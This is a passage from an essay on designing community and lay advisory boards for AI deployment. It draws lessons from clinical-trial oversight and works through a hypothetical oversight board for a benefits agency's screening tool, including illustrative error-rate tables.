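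In Britain, members of the public can have a say at an earlier stage, when researchers want to train AI on databases of patients' records. The research ethics committees described earlier, which include lay members, often don't review these projects. They exempt a project if the database already has general approval and the researchers receive data without identifying details.

In *Public governance of medical artificial intelligence research in the UK*, McKay, Williams and colleagues (2022) compare three other arrangements by asking whether each includes a wide range of people, gives them time to understand the subject, and lets them affect decisions.

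| Arrangement | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' forum | A cross-section of the public studies a question for up to a week or so, then reports | Includes a wide range of people | It disbands, and no official has to act on its report |
| Involvement group | Patients or carers advise researchers over a long period | Members learn, and build ties with decision-makers | Members are disproportionately white, older, middle class and well educated |
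| Data access committee | Members consider requests to use a database | Lay members, where there are any, sit on the committee itself | Often only about two lay members, and little openness about how committees work |

The forums' lack of influence is well documented. McKay and colleagues cite a review of citizens' juries on health policy, which found that decision-making bodies had considered few of the juries' rulings. Involvement groups also risk confusing patients' interests with the public's. A person with cancer may want researchers to use as many records as possible, while a healthy person may care more about who else could see them.

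Stanford's panel is closest to an involvement group. It lasts long enough for members to learn, but it draws on people who already volunteer. A citizens' forum could tell the hospital what the wider public thinks about issues such as asking for consent before AI listens to a consultation, but it would be a slow way to review one tool after another.

McKay and colleagues propose linking the three arrangements, because too little information passes between them. A forum's conclusions about acceptable uses of data could then guide the few lay members on a data access committee, who would otherwise have to rely mostly on their own judgement.

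The AI Centre for Value Based Healthcare, a British consortium that develops and deploys AI for health care, gives patients a more direct role than Stanford does. They sit alongside clinicians, scientists and data protection experts on its Data Allocation Committee, which oversees the consortium's proposals. After the committee had been reviewing proposals for four years, two of its patient members and the centre's lead on AI ethics wrote about it for Understanding Patient Data. Like Mello's co-authors, they belonged to the body they were describing.

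## Which design features carry over to AI deployment

Patients on the British data committee are present when decisions are made, unlike most people in the nine main cases. The table below compares the cases using the same four questions.

| Case | Who chose and paid the members | What they saw, and when | What power they had | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boards at US-funded HIV trials | Mostly the research teams, with US government money | Often protocols that others had already approved | Advice | Details, such as free treatment after one trial |
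| Protesters in Cambodia and Cameroon | Nobody | Very little | No formal power, but they reached governments | Two trials ended |
| Tak and Kilifi | Tak: often official committees. Kilifi: residents. The hosts paid | Tak: planned studies. Kilifi: mostly explanations of studies | Advice | Tak: no recorded refusal. Kilifi: mainly local hiring and relations |
| Lay members of ethics committees | American institutions or British public authorities | Full applications, before anyone enrolled | A vote, usually in a minority | Mostly consent forms |
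| Patient panels in trial design | Mostly the research teams | Often a leaflet or consent form, once | Advice | Little for enrolment. In Quebec, health centres' priorities |
| Patients at the FDA | The FDA chose representatives. Companies funded many groups | Evidence from finished trials | A vote on advice, or a campaign | Possibly two approvals |
| Amsterdam's Participation Council | It nominated members. The city appointed and paid them | Briefings before the pilot | Advice | Fewer variables, but the pilot went ahead |
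| Technology companies' advisers | Mostly the companies | OpenAI: a plan already decided. Axon: a proposed pilot. Meta: disputed posts | Advice, except over single posts at Meta | Axon halted its drones, and Meta changed some policies |
| Stanford's patient panel | The hospital's ethics lab | Plain summaries, usually before use | Advice, through the ethicists | Reported changes, with few details |

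Britain's lay members come closest to combining independent selection, early access and real power. The protesters had the largest effect despite having the least access, but they could not control what their pressure achieved.

### What trials have and AI deployment often lacks

Trial teams know who their participants are, and each participant agrees to take part and can leave. A protocol sets out in advance what will happen to them, so a board can object to a particular page and check later whether the researchers changed it. Ethics committees and regulators must approve the trial before it starts. The team also needs volunteers, which gives people some bargaining power even where no rule does.

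AI systems often affect people who never agreed to their use. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems, and 32% said their system affected people who do not use it. How far the other conditions hold depends on where an organisation uses the system.

| | Hospital | Workplace | Public agency | Consumer chatbot |
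|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable people who consent | Identifiable, but staff may not ask them | Identifiable, but refusing may cost them their job | Identifiable, but refusing may cost them a benefit | Users accept terms, but others affected do not |
| A fixed plan | Until the next update | Until the next update | Until the next update, unless the contract controls updates | Rarely |
| An approval point | The hospital's own committee, and sometimes a regulator | The purchase, and a union's agreement where it has bargaining rights | The purchase, the budget and first use | Mostly the company's own launch decision |
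| A host that needs cooperation | From staff, and from patients who can go elsewhere | From staff, who can work around a bad tool | From staff, but hardly from applicants | From users as a group, but not from any one of them |

Of the four settings, hospitals are most like a clinical trial. A public agency requires signatures at several points, but its applicants cannot threaten to stay away because they need money. The same model may run in all four settings, so a board's design should depend on both the model and how the organisation uses it.

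### An outside mandate

Hosts do not reliably set up boards on their own. Several studies in Lusaka had no board. NIAID could require boards at its trial sites because it controlled funding the researchers needed.

Stanford University has used the same approach for AI. US ethics committees review risks to the people a study enrols, and under federal rules they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying its results. Much AI research has no human participants, so many committees decline to review it. Stanford created a separate Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill this gap.

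*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of a panel that reviewed proposals for grants from a university's AI institute. Applicants had to write down how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. At least two academics from different fields read each proposal, and the institute released no money until the review was over. The panel reviewed 41 proposals, asked 16 teams for further answers, and eventually supported all 41.

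Some teams made commitments in their answers. One team was building AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. The team agreed to design the tutors for use with a teacher in the room.

Twenty-three of the lead researchers on the 35 smaller grants answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. This is promising for a process that rejected nobody, though the evidence is self-reported. Bernstein and colleagues also run the review, and a few applicants had chosen the grant programme because of the review.

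The review had covered more than 160 proposals by November 2024, according to the AI institute Stanford HAI (2024), and the institute still asks applicants for an ethics statement in its *2026 Seed Grants* call for proposals. Reviewers have criticised 26% of the institute's projects for leaving out affected communities, but the panel itself consists of academics, and Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of community members an obvious limitation.

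An outside mandate for an advisory board carries over to AI wherever a funder, buyer or lawmaker controls something that the organization hosting the board needs. A company that pays for its own research can't lose a grant, but a hospital or agency could refuse to buy a tool that no outside board has examined. Politicians can also withdraw the mandate, as Amsterdam's did when they abolished the Participation Council.

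### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act will give some boards a natural moment to comment. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess, before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI, how it could affect people's fundamental rights. They must list the groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks, and the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. They then send the results to a national supervisory authority.

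The article does not require them to consult anyone from those groups. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, part of the Act's preamble, says only that they "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of affected groups, where appropriate. An agency could therefore comply by having only its own staff fill in a form.

The duty will not apply soon either. A 2026 amendment delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as employment, education and access to essential services from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, or AI used as a safety component of those products, will apply from 2 August 2028. Public authorities may have until 2 August 2030 for the high-risk systems they use, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital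 omnibus package*, a law firm's note written before the amendment passed. In the original Act, that deadline was for systems already on the market when the rules began to apply.

CECU (2025), a Spanish consumer federation, compares several existing methods for these assessments, which vary in how much they involve the public. The Council of Europe's method includes stakeholder engagement and an option to stop the project, although its tools for engagement are still in development. A Catalan method has no specific guidance on public participation. A Dutch one encourages reflection but needs a facilitator to prevent superficial answers.

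### Early access

The boards in Lusaka and OpenAI's council gave their advice after their hosts had made the main decisions. This timing is normal in AI development. The practitioners Kallina and colleagues surveyed mostly involved outsiders by having them try a prototype (42%) or test how easy the product was to use (41%). By then a team has usually decided what the system is for.

None of the ten practitioners interviewed had worked out a system's purpose together with its users or other people it would affect. Nearly all said their own managers or the customer's had set it. In the survey, 28% of respondents said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public, so at most one in seven of the teams whose systems affected the public had involved it. Most respondents came from a paid survey platform, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between them is wide.

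Early consultation requires a decision that is still open and a document that describes it. AI projects have both, in the form of business cases, purchasing specifications and test plans, so the technology doesn't prevent it. But managers may not want to hear the answers. Eight of the ten interviewees said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with commercial interests, and one described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

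Giving boards early access carries over well to AI, but it is not enough on its own. A trial board that has read the protocol knows roughly what participants will experience, but a chatbot can change after approval, so a board that approved one in January may know little about the version people are using in June.

### Selection and pay

Residents in Kilifi rejected some of the people chiefs had chosen, which shows that independent selection can produce different members. In AI, the organization running the project usually decides whom to involve. Of the practitioners Kallina and colleagues asked, 44% said developers made that decision, 35% named senior executives, 35% named the legal team, and only 14% named a person responsible for ethics.

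Governments select their advisers in much the same way. In October 2026 Canada's prime minister announced a national council on AI. AI by All's *Canada’s National AI Council Must Include Civil Society* complained that the members included researchers, investors and executives, but nobody clearly designated to represent civil society. The campaigners have an interest in the outcome because they want seats for organisations like their own. But a council that advises on public services would learn something from people who depend on those services.

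An outsider needs a defined group from which to choose board members independently. An ombudsman could invite people at random from a hospital's patient list, an employer's payroll or an agency's register of applicants. A chatbot company has a list of its users but no list of the people its answers affect indirectly, such as pupils whose teachers use the chatbot for marking. Independent selection therefore suits local uses of AI much better than global products.

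Independent pay is easier to arrange because it doesn't require a list. A city or hospital could set aside several years of payments in a smaller version of the trust Meta created for its Oversight Board.

### Training, and boards that outlast one project

Members who join a board for one product have to learn about AI and the host institution at the same time, and then they leave. Some American universities have a better model in research review boards, which comment on studies from across the institution and continue after any one grant ends. A hospital or agency that will buy several AI tools could set up a similar board, whose members would remember what the last supplier promised.

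The host also needs to find out whether such a board works. In *Development and Pilot of a Tool Evaluating Community-Engaged Group Processes*, Allen, Graff and colleagues (2025) describe a 35-item questionnaire written jointly by academics and community members. They tried it on five advisory groups at a health research centre and got 23 replies from 59 requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores for how the groups worked ranged from 0.85 to 0.89, and the score for their effect on research was 0.79.

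Discussions with eight community members brought out complaints that those reassuring average scores did not show. The institution kept control of funding and final decisions, and staff did not always tell members what had happened to their advice. A board for AI should use both discussions and a questionnaire. It should also keep a list of what the host changed, because members' opinions cannot establish that.

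Training for board members carries over, but with different content. Lessons on what an error rate means and whom a system gets wrong most often will apply to the next tool too, whereas lessons on how one model works will soon be out of date.

### Enough members, with votes that count

One lay member among five cannot block a study. In Quebec, however, patients shifted health centres' priorities without a majority, which suggests that several well-prepared members can influence decisions. A lone patient may find it harder to disagree. Allen and colleagues found weak signs in their pilot that community members felt pressure to conform, although the sample was too small to be sure.

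A vote matters most on a committee that makes the decision. Axon, for example, could go ahead with its drone pilot however its advisory board voted. Hospitals and public agencies have committees that choose AI tools, and a few seats on those could matter more than a majority on an advisory panel. When a company's managers make the decision, a vote by advisers only records how many of them disagreed, though that record is still useful if the public can see it.

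### A duty to answer in writing

Meta has to answer its Oversight Board in public, so outsiders can check how much of the board's advice it has carried out. They can't check how much of its council's advice OpenAI has carried out.

A written answer to the board's advice carries over to AI more easily than any other feature because it needs only a named person who is responsible for the decision. It does not depend on consent, a fixed plan or the need to recruit participants. A company worried about trade secrets can usually explain why it rejected advice without revealing how its product works.

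The quality of the answer matters, as an exchange at Stanford shows. Researchers wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work, and recognised that oppressive employers might use them for surveillance. The ethics panel asked what they would do about this. They first explained how they would protect the data they collected, but not what would happen once a company sold the technology. After further discussion, they promised to explain the importance of the privacy features in every paper from the project. The second answer is better, but explaining the features in papers is weak protection for employees whose managers have bought the sensor.

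A useful rule would require the host to state what it will change, by what date, and where outsiders can check the change. If the host rejects the advice, it should give a reason that addresses the objection.

### Freedom to publish

Public resignations worked at Axon because the company needed schools and parents to trust it. A firm that sells screening software to government agencies may be unknown to the people its software affects, and bad press may hardly reach its customers. In that case, the board should publish its criticism of the agency, because the agency's leaders answer to elected politicians.

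Members also need to be able to disagree with the deploying organization without fear of retaliation. A welfare claimant, for example, may worry about how a caseworker will handle their next application. Publishing in the board's name, without saying how each member voted, would reduce that risk.

The board's freedom to publish carries over if the host and board agree in advance on what must stay secret. This should include personal data and unreleased designs, but not the board's conclusions.

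### The power to stop

Unlike ethics committees, community advisory boards normally cannot stop a study. Some ethicists think communities should have a right to refuse research, much as individuals do. One of them, Neuhaus, wants communities near field trials of genetically modified animals to control what researchers do around their homes, pets and playgrounds.

In *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (2026), Steel, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, quotes this view and rejects it for most research. If a community's consent worked like a patient's, a refusal would be final no matter how much good the study might do. Steel considers two versions of the claim.

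In one version, everyone a study might harm has a right to refuse. But nearly every trial affects outsiders a little, for example by making it harder to park near the clinic, so one objector could stop almost any research. People also impose small risks on each other all the time without asking. A driver slightly endangers pedestrians, but staying at home would slightly raise the risk that the floor collapses on the neighbour below. If the pedestrians and the neighbour each had a veto, the driver could neither drive nor stay at home.

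In the other version, the right belongs to the community as a whole. Steel accepts that communities should set the rules they live under, but thinks they already do so through elected governments. Researchers who follow the law of a democratic country therefore have the community's permission.

Governments often represent sex workers, migrants and poor people badly, but Steel argues that only severe failures should cancel a government's permission for research. Governments also make rules on taxes, housing and clean air for these groups, and if all poor representation cancelled permission for research, it would cancel the authority of those rules too, leaving no real government with any authority. When a state plainly cannot speak for a group, Steel compares the group to an unconscious patient with no relatives. Doctors may treat such a patient if waiting is dangerous and the choice depends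 little on personal values, but otherwise they should try to find out what the patient wants.

This is a strong argument against giving every board a veto, but it is weaker for many uses of AI. In Steel's examples from medicine, each participant has given individual consent, whatever the community thinks. People who apply to a welfare office that screens them by algorithm have no such choice, so they may only be able to refuse collectively. A drug trial also needs specific permission from an ethics committee, while an agency may start using an algorithm without asking anyone outside the agency. Amsterdam's elected councillors heard about Smart Check only just before the pilot, so it is hard to see their silence as the community's permission.

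Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the broader case that people whose lives AI shapes, and whose data helped to build it, should share the power to decide its goals and acceptable risks. They adapt Arnstein's ladder into four tiers. In the lowest tier, people are merely consumers who may fill in a feedback form. They also warn that inviting people to take part without giving them real power can become "participation-washing". The case studies give their argument some support, since several hosts went ahead despite their advisers' clear objections.

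But a veto favours whatever already exists, even when the alternative is better. Amsterdam dropped its algorithm and went back to caseworkers whose screening was also biased. Ending the trials in Cambodia and Cameroon delayed research into a pill that prevents HIV. A small board can also be wrong about what the people it represents would choose, and those people cannot vote it out.

A power to delay avoids most of these problems. The board could suspend a launch for a fixed period and refer the dispute to a body with a better claim to decide, such as an elected council or a regulator. This carries over well to public agencies. If no outside authority oversees a company's product, lawmakers would have to create one first, and until then the company's advisers will have to rely on publicity.

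### Which changes to a model need a review?

The Tak Province board considered 28 studies in its first 30 meetings, which took place over roughly five years. At that pace, the board could examine about six studies a year.

If an AI company released four models every seven weeks, it would release about 30 a year, and a board like Tak's would need five years to review them. By then, most of the models would no longer be in use. Small groups of members could take turns reviewing releases, as they do at Stanford, but most releases probably don't warrant a meeting.

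Medical researchers must submit an amendment when they change a study's design, and ethics committees' approvals expire after a set period, such as three years. For AI, a change in how a system affects people is a better trigger for a new review than a new version number.

| Change | What the board does |
|---|---|
| The host uses the system for a new purpose, or on a new group of people | Reviews it first |
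| The system starts to use a new kind of personal data | Reviews it first |
| A person no longer checks the result before it takes effect | Reviews it first |
| Errors for any group rise above an agreed limit | Reviews it first |
| A new version has the same uses, and its errors stay within the limits | Reads a short notice, and examines a few such versions at random |
| Engineers urgently repair a dangerous fault | Reviews it afterwards, by a fixed date |

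The limit on errors should apply to the total change since the last version the board reviewed. Otherwise, small changes can add up unnoticed. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 4% of disabled applicants and the limit is an increase of one percentage point. Four updates that each add half a point would raise the rate to 6%, and each would pass if staff compared it only with the previous version. If staff compared each update with the version the board reviewed, the third would exceed the limit.

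Someone outside the product team should also decide whether a change requires an updated assessment. Under the AI Act, an organisation must update its assessment if it considers that something relevant has changed, so the judgement is left to the people who would have to do the extra work.

A company that makes a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use of it, and neither can its board. The HIV trial networks faced a similar difficulty and had one board to review the network's plans and others for each site. An AI company's board could review what a model can do and what the company allows, while boards at hospitals and agencies could review how its use affects their own patients and applicants.

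### A board for a benefits agency

An agency in an EU country might want to buy an AI tool to choose which benefit applications to investigate. It knows who its applicants are, and it must make several decisions before the tool affects anyone. Unlike volunteers in a trial, the applicants cannot safely refuse, so the board's rules have to give them the bargaining power that volunteers get from being able to refuse.

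The elected council should create the board, because the agency could too easily abolish a board it had created itself. Twelve members would bring a range of experience while still giving everyone a chance to speak. The country's ombudsman could fill eight seats by inviting a random selection of recent applicants, balanced by age, disability and family situation. Claimants' organisations could fill two more. Those ten members would then choose two specialists, perhaps a statistician and a welfare lawyer.

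Members should receive an hourly fee from the council's budget, and the law should ensure that the fee does not reduce their benefits. Otherwise some of them would lose money by serving. They also need a written guarantee that membership will not affect how the agency treats their own claims.

| Stage | What the board sees | What the agency must do |
|---|---|---|
| Before inviting bids | The problem, the caseworkers' error rates, and other ways to solve it | Explain why it wants a tool at all |
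| Before signing | The supplier's test results for different groups, and the draft contract | Secure the right to test the tool, to hear about updates in advance, and to cancel |
| Test on past applications | A comparison with the caseworkers | Publish the results |
| Before first use | The assessment of effects on rights, and the error limits | Wait for the board's written opinion |
| Every six months | Errors, complaints and updates | Answer the board's advice within 30 days |

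The test on past applications is where the members and specialists most need each other. Suppose the agency runs the tool on 2,000 old applications that caseworkers have already screened. Investigators re-examine every application that either the tool or the caseworkers flagged, without knowing which of them flagged it and with no consequences for the applicants. The results might look like this:

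| | Wrongly flagged by caseworkers | Wrongly flagged by the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 400 single parents | 12 (3.0%) | 20 (5.0%) |
| 1,600 other applicants | 64 (4.0%) | 40 (2.5%) |
| All 2,000 applicants | 76 (3.8%) | 60 (3.0%) |

The tool treats single parents worse, but someone who saw only the last row would think it was fairer to everyone. The statistician could point out that a gap between 12 and 20 might be due to chance, and ask for a larger test. With 8,000 applications, the same rates would produce 48 and 80 wrongly flagged parents, a gap that would be hard to explain by chance. A single parent on the board might recognise the cause, for example that irregular maintenance payments look like undeclared income. The whole board could then discuss whether fewer needless investigations overall would justify more of them for single parents.

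For all of this, the board needs the error rates, a list of the data the tool uses, and a description of what happens to people after the tool flags them, but not the supplier's code. It could publish its whole opinion except for personal data and the exact score that triggers an investigation, because publishing that score might help people cheat.

If seven of the 12 members oppose the tool, they could delay its first use for eight weeks and require the elected council to vote in public, though the council could still approve it. After launch, the agency should suspend the tool automatically if errors for any group exceed the agreed limit, so that members do not have to argue the case again. The agency would also attach the board's opinion to the assessment it sends to the supervisory authority. Since the duty to send that assessment may not apply until December 2027 or later, the council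 should write these rules into its own law and into the contract.

Twelve members who each spent five hours on each of eight meetings a year would work 480 hours, and paying them €25 an hour would cost €12,000. That is about 2% of what Amsterdam spent on Smart Check, though the agency would also have to pay for a moderator, a secretary and the larger tests.
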